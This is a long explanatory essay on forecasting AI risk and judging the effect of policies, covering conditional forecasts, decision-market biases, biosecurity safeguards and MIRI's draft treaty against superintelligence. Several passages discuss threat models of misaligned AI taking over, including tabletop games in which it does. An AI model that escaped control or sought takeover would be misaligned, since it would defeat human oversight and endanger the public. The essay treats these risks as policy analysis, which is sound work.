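The participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. Even if the policy caused the entire 23-point gap, a very successful campaign that raised the chance of adoption to 17% would have lowered the chance of self-improvement by only 2.3 points.

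Participants also expected limits on computing power to increase the number of developers at the frontier, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power. They put the chance of more than ten frontier developers in 2030 at 68% with limits and 51% without. The group that discussed this thought the limits would still be worthwhile, since the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm from any extra racing.

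Some of the workshop's dated forecasts have now come due.

| Event | Chance given in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory US reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Happened in October 2023, by executive order |
| An open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Happened, counting models whose weights anyone can download |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably happened in Seoul in May 2024 |
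| Both main candidates discuss AI meaningfully in the 2024 US presidential debate | 40% | Did not happen |
| The US president publicly opposes AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | Did not happen |
| US limits on computing power for AI by 2027 | 15% | Not adopted |
| A US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Still open |

The entry for Seoul depends on wording. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised there not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The reporting rule is the clearest surprise. Participants thought it unlikely, but the government adopted it within months, though a later president revoked it. Half a dozen outcomes are too few to judge anyone's calibration, and none tests the workshop's estimates of what a policy would change. The United States never restricted models' access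 to their own APIs, so nobody can check whether 67% was a good forecast. The 90% forecast is almost as hard to check, because Metaculus published it without a date or a test for what counts as self-improvement.

Metaculus also reported an 80% chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030, defined broadly enough to include any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from one of five major powers to express concern in public. The median forecast for an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 2%.

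### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the conditional-trees project, published a more careful study of a narrower danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then revised their estimates under different assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

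The median expert began at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% on the further supposition that two kinds of safeguard were in force:

- **Controls on AI models.** The most capable models are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can download them, and the company protects them against jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
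- **Screening of DNA orders.** Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, nearly nine tenths of the increase. That is encouraging for a fairly modest set of rules. But the estimate is for both safeguards together, so a legislator who votes for DNA screening alone can't expect to reduce the risk to 0.4%. The experts also didn't think the safeguards would remove the risk that exists without AI. A yearly risk of 0.4% still adds up to about 4% over a decade.

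In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. When the researchers had the comparison run, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

In a follow-up, forecasters erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how much AI would help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had mid-2025 language models, including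 some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% among superforecasters.

The forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a virology test and overestimated how much it would help an amateur in the lab. A policy estimate that starts from "if AI passes this test" depends on both judgments. Before seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster in the follow-up put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, although AI had already met the condition under which the earlier experts had forecast 1.5%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the panels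 were different and the follow-up also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, the gap suggests that the risk people say they would assign if something happened may be a poor guide to the risk they assign once it has.

After learning the results, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Newer models may help novices more, and the forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if AI multiplied the success rate by five in a future trial.

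### The 2026 expert panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It was much larger than the biological study and covered far more dangers, but it left the policies vague, while the biological study told participants which safeguards to imagine. The survey used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, participants anonymously gave ratings and reasons, read what the others wrote, and could then change their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known participant to sway the group.

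The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so the threshold is far below extinction. They gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table below shows the mean estimates for four of the risks the experts considered most severe.

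| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 17% | 7% |

The estimate for misaligned AI fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. The estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. These figures can't be added together because a single disaster could belong to several categories.

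Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured a licensing law and another voluntary testing. This makes it hard to attribute the 9-point fall for weapons and cyberattacks to any specific measure a legislature could pass. The fall is also little evidence about the effect of a ban on superintelligence, which few people would describe as a pragmatic mitigation. The panel's answers are more useful as evidence that experts expect substantial danger to remain under ordinary policy than as a guide to which policy to choose.

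### What remains under the most ambitious plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has estimated the risk under much stronger action. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover.

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of slow development and heavy investment in safety.
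- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C:** the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on the problem.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, in which the major powers cooperate and safety researchers get a decade, and at 75% under Plan E. By this estimate, the risk is much lower under Plan A, but the plan is not sufficient to rule out a takeover.

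The 68 points also don't measure the effect of a treaty, because a world in Plan A has large safety budgets as well as cooperative governments. Given how likely each situation is, Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence, rather than having everyone work towards Plan A.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The project's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the team gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. Together, these estimates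 give a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe under it. Kokotajlo still favours the plan because he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions.

These are two people's judgments about somewhat different outcomes, so the gap between 7% and 15% may not mean much. Both forecasters take the danger very seriously. Kokotajlo is also promoting the plan he is assessing, so he would have a motive to say that a decade-long slowdown would be enough. That makes his 15% stronger evidence than the same number from an opponent.

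His team has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems through a crisis. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average. Some still ended badly. In one, governments restricted computing power without requiring companies to open up their research. Alignment research made little progress, and after a few years a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator. The exercises are useful for finding ways a plan could fail, but they can't supply a probability, because there were so few games and the players partly share the organisers' assumptions.

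### Should such numbers inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to cite similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers can for large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and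 the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

A good track record normally helps people decide which forecaster to believe, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so for very rare events. They calculate how many forecasts it would take to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second forecaster might put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

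If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree on only a fraction ε of events, where ε is the 1% floor. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, the average penalty on those events is also about ε, so the gap across all events is about ε². Random noise in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting a gap of ε² takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the gap is about ε³, and detecting it takes roughly a trillion forecasts.

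This is a strong objection to treating a 1% extinction risk as established, and it also applies to the 0.3% in the biological study. It is weaker against the larger numbers, because a few dozen outcomes would expose the error of someone who habitually said 75% about events with a 7% chance. The problem with relying on past cases remains, since skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting takeover by AI.

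Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI could change everything are more likely to become AI researchers, and worries about existential risk are common among forecasters. They discuss reasons for underestimation only in passing, because they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom. They think a government should be able to explain a burdensome restriction to the people it affects, and that citing a forecast of 10% doesn't explain it. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

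One reader replied beneath the essay that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast about an unprecedented event themselves when they assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The reader added that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also want policies that help if it turns out to be high. The reply identifies a real inconsistency, but it doesn't make the numerical forecasts more reliable. The rest of the disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Some people think companies must justify exposing the public to a possible catastrophe, and no forecasting method can settle whether they are right.

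A second reader objected that, with AI, it is hard to say what would happen without the policy. This objection is more damaging to forecasts of policy effects. Without a policy on asteroids, nobody would try to deflect them. AI companies, however, already work on making their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. Two forecasters asked about the risk "without mitigation" may therefore imagine very different amounts of safety work. The vague scenarios in the 2026 expert panel have this weakness.

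Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, take a position in between. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to use forecasts to work out which futures to prepare for, rather than to optimise policy around a single number. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional questions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given decision would change that chance.

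Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer-term, more measurable outcomes, such as how AI affects people's performance at work. Both camps could therefore support forecasting questions about a policy's intermediate steps, such as whether DNA screening stops test orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers could answer such a question within months, as Active Site did when it tested whether AI helps novices in a laboratory.

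## Does a conditional forecast show what a policy causes?

A conditional forecast usually doesn't show what a policy causes, because the futures in which governments adopt the policy may differ from the rest in other ways.

Statisticians write a conditional forecast as P(A|B), the probability of A given that someone observes B. A legislator needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if someone imposes B. Rain is likely on days when most people carry umbrellas, so P(rain|umbrellas) is high. Handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain, so P(rain|do(umbrellas)) is the usual chance of rain. The two probabilities differ because dark clouds bring rain and also lead people to carry umbrellas, which statisticians call confounding.

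### Limits that follow a disaster

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that participants in the 2023 workshop gave US limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They reasoned that a frightening incident would win support for proposals that politicians had been ignoring.

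Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 50% and the limits have no effect on it. The workshop's forecasts then imply the following for 200 possible futures.

| | Limits | No limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No disaster | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Share with a disaster | 75% | 44% | 50% |

A forecaster who understood all this would correctly put the chance of disaster at 75% given limits and 44% given none. Someone who read those numbers as effects would conclude that limits raise the risk by 31 percentage points. In fact the limits caused nothing, and if a government had imposed them at the start, the chance of disaster would still have been 50%. (The even chance only keeps the arithmetic simple. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the two figures are 43% and 16%.)

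Counting only disasters that happen after the limits take effect rules out reverse causation, since a later disaster can't cause earlier limits, but it doesn't rule out confounding. Rapid AI progress, for example, might make both regulation and disasters more likely. Forecasters on Metaculus gave US limits on computing power before 2050 a 30% chance if machines match human intelligence by 2040, and 15% if they don't. If that kind of progress also raises the risk of disaster, limits will tend to be adopted when the risk is already higher, which will make them look less useful than they are.

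### Treaties that cautious governments sign

The bias can also run the other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty on AI has no effect on the risk of catastrophe, and that half of all possible worlds are cautious and half are reckless. In cautious worlds, governments have a 40% chance of signing the treaty, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. In reckless worlds, they have a 10% chance of signing, and the risk is 15%.

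Governments sign the treaty in 250 of 1,000 worlds. Of these worlds, 200 have cautious governments and 50 have reckless ones, so on average 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 of them, or 7%, suffer a catastrophe. Among the 750 worlds where governments don't sign, the risk is 11%. The worthless treaty appears to reduce the risk by 4 percentage points because cautious governments are more likely to sign it.

Both biases could affect the same forecast, and you can't tell from the two conditional numbers alone which is stronger. A 4-point gap could appear with a useless treaty, as in this example, or with an excellent treaty that governments sign only when they are already in serious danger.

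Metaculus users can create "conditional pairs", in which forecasters predict an outcome both if an event happens and if it doesn't. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (Metaculus, 2023) suggests pairing events that are likely to be driven by the same factor. This works well for finding interesting correlations but makes confounding likely. Metaculus acknowledges on another page that it is "difficult to completely disentangle where the causality comes from".

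Scoring doesn't solve the problem, because Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. In one pair of questions, 12 forecasters predicted when AI would be able to develop AI software. They expected this in July 2028 if the United States limited computing power before 2026, and in April 2027 if it didn't. The United States imposed no such limits, so Metaculus annulled the 2028 forecast, and nobody will find out whether limits would have been followed by a 15-month delay.

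### Markets that refund some bets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using decision markets to choose policies. People bet on an outcome, such as whether emissions will rise, on the condition that a particular policy becomes law. If the policy doesn't become law, everyone gets their money back. Under "futarchy", Hanson's proposed form of government, voters would choose the goals and these markets would choose the policies. The idea appeals partly because people who forecast badly lose money.

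Refunds distort the prices, however, because bettors care only about the futures in which their bets stand. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight gives the example of someone who acts on a proposal only if its market closes above 25%. Suppose the price is now 30% and you think the true probability of success is 20%. If you are right, other traders will probably come to agree with you, the price will fall below 25%, and you will get a refund instead of a profit. Your bet is likely to stand only if you were wrong. Pessimists therefore have little reason to bet, and the price stays too high.

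Dynomight later sharpened the argument with a thought experiment about two coins, and in 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned it into a real market. Hanson quotes the rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A day before trading closes, everyone learns which side coin B always lands on. At the close, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and pays $1 per contract if it lands heads. Bets on the other coin are void.

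Before the reveal, coin B is slightly less likely than coin A to land heads, so a market that measured the chance of heads would price coin B at $0.59. Traders quickly pushed the price to about $0.90.

They had good reason to. Suppose a trader buys a coin B contract for *x* dollars.

- **Coin B always lands heads (59%).** Its price rises after the reveal, the organiser flips it, and the trader gains 1 − *x*.
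- **Coin B always lands tails (41%).** Its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A instead, and the trader gets a refund.

The expected gain is 0.59 × (1 − *x*), which is positive at any price below $1. The break-even price is therefore $1, even though the coin has only a 59% chance of landing heads.

Traders may have stopped at $0.90 because they weren't sure the market would choose correctly. Let α be the chance that the organiser ends up flipping the wrong coin after the reveal. A buyer can now lose money, when coin B always lands tails and the organiser flips it anyway. The break-even price becomes

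*x* = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

An error rate of about 14% gives a price of $0.90. At 50%, the choice of coin is random, and the price falls to the correct $0.59.

By the time this market closed, its prices were right, because everyone knew what coin B was. Dynomight designed a second version in which the bias can last until the close. Each day, the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, and a 2 reveals coin B. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so the expected gain on a coin B contract bought at price *x* is half of 0.59 × (1 − *x*) plus half of (0.59 − *x*), assuming that coin B has the higher price if the market closes before the reveal. The expected gain is zero when *x* is about $0.74. The market could then close with coin B at $0.74 and coin A at $0.60, and the organiser would flip coin B even though it has the worse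 odds.

Suppose that instead of coin B we have a treaty whose inspections may turn out to be excellent or worthless, and that governments will find out which before they ratify it. Bets on what happens "if they ratify" will mostly reflect the excellent version, because governments would reject a treaty with worthless inspections. The price of these bets could be a good forecast of how a ratified treaty will perform, but it would be a poor guide for a government that has to decide today, before anyone has tested the inspections.

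### Why Hanson considers the flaw minor

Hanson agrees that prices in both coin markets are badly biased and that basing decisions on them naively would be a mistake. Hanson's slides for a talk called *Conditional Markets* had already listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem. The dispute is mostly about how often this bias matters.

According to Hanson, the bias arises only when someone decides using information that appeared after traders set the price. If the price already reflects everything the decision-maker knows, the conditional and causal estimates agree. Organisers can get close to this by letting insiders trade and by announcing the decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organisers can hold a market at each possible moment and include "wait" as an option. In the second coin game, traders would choose each day between coin A, coin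 B and waiting.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also describes a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. The board knows exactly what the shares would be worth in each case, but traders know only roughly. The traders' best estimates favour firing the chief executive, but the conditional prices favour keeping them. This happens because the board will keep the chief executive only when that is the better choice, and bets on "keep" are cancelled otherwise. Hanson designed the example as a worst case and, after varying how closely the two share values are related, concluded that the problem is rare overall.

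*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (Manifold newsletter, 2025) also criticizes the coin test, comparing the flaw it shows to gerrymandering, which is a real weakness of elections but doesn't discredit them altogether. It objects that the test needs exactly known odds, a scheduled reveal and a decision that follows automatically from the price. Those features do make the bias unusually large and easy to see. But the scheduled reveal has many real counterparts, since legislators hold hearings, commission studies and read intelligence reports between the first forecast and the final vote.

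Hanson's conditions suit a company board that has set up a market to get advice, but they fit an AI treaty badly. Heads of government know their own intentions and have secret intelligence, and they are unlikely to trade on either. Negotiations can also last for years with no fixed date for a decision. The flaw may be minor for a carefully run decision market, but it is serious for anyone who infers a policy's effect from an ordinary pair of conditional forecasts, as most readers of the 2023 workshop's results would have to.

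### Remedies and what they cost

If a lottery decides whether a policy takes effect, its adoption is not evidence of how cautious or frightened people are. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision-maker chooses freely, with the market prices as advice. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides whether the policy is adopted.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) sets out the mathematics for a market used to choose the policy. Every option must have some chance φ of being chosen, and the organiser multiplies the payout on the chosen option by 1/φ. An option with a 5% chance would pay 20 times the usual amount. A bettor's expected payout is then φ × (1/φ) times the ordinary payout. The φ cancels, so the bettor can ignore the chance of a refund and bet honestly. Always choosing the favourite breaks the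 scheme, because the other options then have no chance of being chosen and 1/φ is undefined.

A government that makes some decisions at random will sometimes have to do what it believes is wrong. With Dynomight's die, this would happen about once in 40 decisions. Hanson thinks randomly rejecting a change does much less harm than randomly making one. He suggests rejecting 5% of the proposals a market would have accepted, although this could leave the forecasts for adopted proposals biased. Probably no government would let a die decide whether to ban superintelligence, but a regulator might accept a lottery for smaller questions, such as which data centres to inspect first.

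Frequent refunds also discourage betting. Manifold's newsletter points out that a trader who can earn 4% in a savings account has little reason to correct a long-term price if there is a 50% chance of a refund. With the 20-sided die, the chance of a refund is 95%.

A very close vote is something like a lottery, because luck more or less picks the winner. Hanson has therefore proposed election markets in which bets stand only if the vote is nearly tied. A question about a treaty could similarly count only if ratification passes or fails by a vote or two. But few votes are that close, and a narrow win may itself change the outcome, for example by encouraging opponents to repeal the treaty.

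**Asking just before the decision.** Alexander (2026), in *Mantic Monday*, imagines a market on which US party would do more for the economy. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would boost the economy and make a Republican win more likely. Either way, growth would be 3 percentage points higher under the Democrats. The conditional forecasts are 5.3% growth if the Democrats win and 3.9% if the Republicans do, a gap of 1.4 points, which is less than half of the true difference.

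Alexander proposes a second pair of markets, in which people bet today on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, so it will no longer distort the comparison. The expected prices, averaged over both possibilities, are 6.25% and 3.25%, which restores the 3-point difference.

Researchers could ask forecasters today to predict what a panel will estimate on the eve of a treaty's ratification vote about the risk with and without the treaty. As Alexander admits, this doesn't remove the influence of facts that are still hidden at that point. Those might include how determined the leaders privately are to control AI, which is what made the useless treaty above look good.

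**Holding background conditions fixed.** Forecasters can also estimate the risk separately for each kind of world. In the treaty example, they would answer 5% with or without the treaty in cautious worlds, and 15% with or without it in reckless ones. Since each kind of world has a 50% chance, the risk is 10% either way, and the treaty's true effect of zero becomes visible. In general, if *c* stands for the possible background conditions,

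P(A|do(B)) = the sum, over every *c*, of P(A|B, *c*) × P(*c*).

This works only if *c* covers everything that affects both the policy and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) applies the method to an invented US election in which the winner has no effect on the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. The probability of an attack is 1/3 conditional on one candidate winning and 1/4 conditional on the other winning, because whether the North Korean leader stays in power is linked to both the election result and the risk. Once forecasters account for this, both figures become 2/7.

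However, each yes-or-no background condition doubles the number of questions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, so forecasters would need 2,048 estimates of the risk, one with the policy and one without it for each combination. Only one of those estimates could apply to what actually happens. Experts may also disagree about which conditions matter. Dynomight, who dislikes this remedy, adds that it goes wrong if researchers hold fixed something that the policy changes. If a treaty works by making companies slow down, comparing only worlds with equally fast companies would hide its benefit.

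### A test in a simulated world

Researchers can run a computer game twice from the same position, which they can't do with history. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasting in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. AI models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict what will happen later. To test forecasts about an intervention, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing and let the altered game continue. They could then score forecasts of P(A|do(B)) against what happened in the altered game.

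One intervention turned a civilization into a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. On average, each of the nine models, all from 2025, forecast the altered game better when told about the change. Their scores improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, adding an empty condition to the question barely changed the model's Brier score, its average squared error (0.165, compared with 0.169 without the condition). With the real switch to a republic, the error rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the intervention itself and not merely to the word "if". But its forecasts for the switch were less accurate than answering 50% to every question, which would score 0.25.

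The benchmark has not yet tested whether forecasters confuse the two kinds of probability. That test would also require forecasts about civilizations that became republics on their own, which may already have been doing better. The researchers plan to collect such cases from many games but did not release any with the paper. They describe the intervention tests as demonstrations, and Freeciv's rule-based opponents are much simpler than real governments, so good results in the game would be weak evidence that anyone can predict the effect of an AI treaty.

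### Wording a question about an AI policy

A survey has one advantage over a market: nobody has to settle a bet, so researchers can ask directly about an imposed policy. A question might read:

> Suppose that a lottery unrelated to events in AI decides whether the attached treaty between the United States and China takes effect on 1 July 2027. If it does, what is the chance that AI causes a disaster that kills more than a million people between that date and the end of 2036? What is the chance if it does not, and both governments remain free to adopt other measures?

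Because of the lottery, forecasters have no reason to treat the treaty as a sign of caution or alarm. The start date excludes disasters that might have prompted the treaty. The attached text keeps forecasters from imagining different policies, as participants in the 2026 expert survey may have done. The last clause specifies the alternative to the treaty.

Governments may also ignore a treaty that was decided by lottery, since they didn't choose it. The researchers have to specify whether forecasters should assume that both countries comply or include the chance of cheating in their estimates. If forecasters assume compliance, they estimate the effect of a treaty that both countries follow, which is probably larger than the effect of signing one.

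It also helps to ask the ordinary conditional question, about a treaty that governments choose to sign, and compare the answers. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 7% with a treaty and 11% without one when governments choose, but at 10% in both cases when a lottery decides, thinks that signing indicates lower risk but that the treaty does not reduce it. Researchers who asked only the ordinary question might count that person as a supporter of the treaty.

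## What must go right for a treaty against superintelligence to work?

A treaty against superintelligence could fail if governments stop cooperating, inspectors miss a hidden data centre, better algorithms make the limits useless, or researchers waste the time the treaty gives them. The most detailed proposal so far is the international agreement that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles are specific enough to check one step at a time.

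### Writing down the steps

People who evaluate social programmes have a method for working out what must go right. *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (Weiss, 1995) advises them to write out a programme's theory of change, the steps and assumptions by which its designers expect it to work, and then to collect evidence on each one. Weiss's example is a scheme that teaches job skills to disadvantaged young people. They have to hear about it, attend, learn something and apply for jobs, and local employers have to hire them. Many of these steps fail in practice, and Weiss thought that even the best schemes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. An evaluator who measures only employment can't tell whether a scheme failed because the teaching was poor or because there were no jobs.

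Weiss writes that "in a sense, all policy is theory," because every policy assumes that doing A will bring about B. But theory-based evaluation is harder to apply than to describe. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published evaluations of this type and found that the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the programme's theory.

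An analyst can build the chain by working backward from the goal, asking at each step what must be true first. MIRI's goal is for nobody to build superintelligence until people can do so safely. Researchers therefore need time to learn how, and they get it only if nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime. That requires limits that work, inspectors who can check them, and governments that stay committed. For each step, the analyst also asks what evidence would show that it is failing.

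| Step | Main assumption | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China lead a coalition | Both fear superintelligence more than falling behind | One of them blocks an inspection |
| Members limit the size of training runs | AI trained below the limit is not dangerous | A model below the limit shows dangerous abilities |
| Inspectors track the chips | Nobody can hide enough chips to matter | Sales records list chips that no declared site contains |
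| Members restrict research | Few people can do it, and most will obey | Models improve with no increase in computing power |
| Outsiders and leavers hold back | Sanctions and threats deter them | A country builds its own unmonitored chip supply |
| Researchers use the time well | Alignment is solvable during the halt | Years pass without an agreed way to verify alignment |

John Mayne's contribution analysis uses the same kind of chain to judge a programme after it has begun. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* explains that it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference if the steps happened, the assumptions held and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. Making a difference here means being one essential part of a package of causes, much like Mackie's short circuit. MandE NEWS's *Making causal claims* quotes the evaluator Michael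 Patton, who worries that this test is so weak that evaluators will almost never find that a programme contributed nothing. For a treaty that doesn't exist yet, evaluators can only do the early part of the analysis, which is to set out the chain and look for weak links.

### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, which would decide everything by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training runs and update the limits. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow these two, attracted by access to AI chips or pushed by sanctions.

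Neither government currently wants such a deal, but Scher and colleagues think leaders would act if they understood the danger. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, adds that political will for many policies is lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a wave of public concern could change things quickly. That has happened with some policies, but for many others the will never came. MIRI also proposes a gradual route. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then exchange information about their most powerful systems and test inspection methods together before agreeing to any limits.

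The treaty would also work only if the United States and China kept cooperating after they signed it. Under the draft, members can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, which is a weakness because either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Either could also veto a finding that it had broken the rules.

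*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a fifteen-member council that can approve an inspection by majority vote. Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because they think it can change the rules faster and reflects who holds power over AI. They would have each of the two powers run its own intelligence effort, with full access to the technical body's data, instead of relying on votes. This might well reveal a violation, but the country that discovered it would then have to negotiate, withdraw or use force.

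### A limit on training

The agreement measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Members would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission.

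This step assumes that AI trained below the limit is safe, but nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they limit computing power because people can measure it in advance. To leave a margin for error, they set the limit slightly below the level of good models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals from other experts that would start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

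A training limit also does nothing about existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, which nobody can take back. Scher and colleagues accepted this because the AI of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They wrote that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. They say such controls would be more invasive, and that it is unclear how hard the monitoring would be. AI may already have reached that point, since it now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. A treaty signed now might therefore need a large component that the draft lacks.

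### Finding the chips

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and the supply of these chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Under the agreement, members would track new chips from the factory onwards. They would also move every existing cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to declared sites. Inspectors there would use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to check that nobody was doing banned training.

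The smaller the cluster, the harder it is to find, but also the longer it takes to do anything forbidden.

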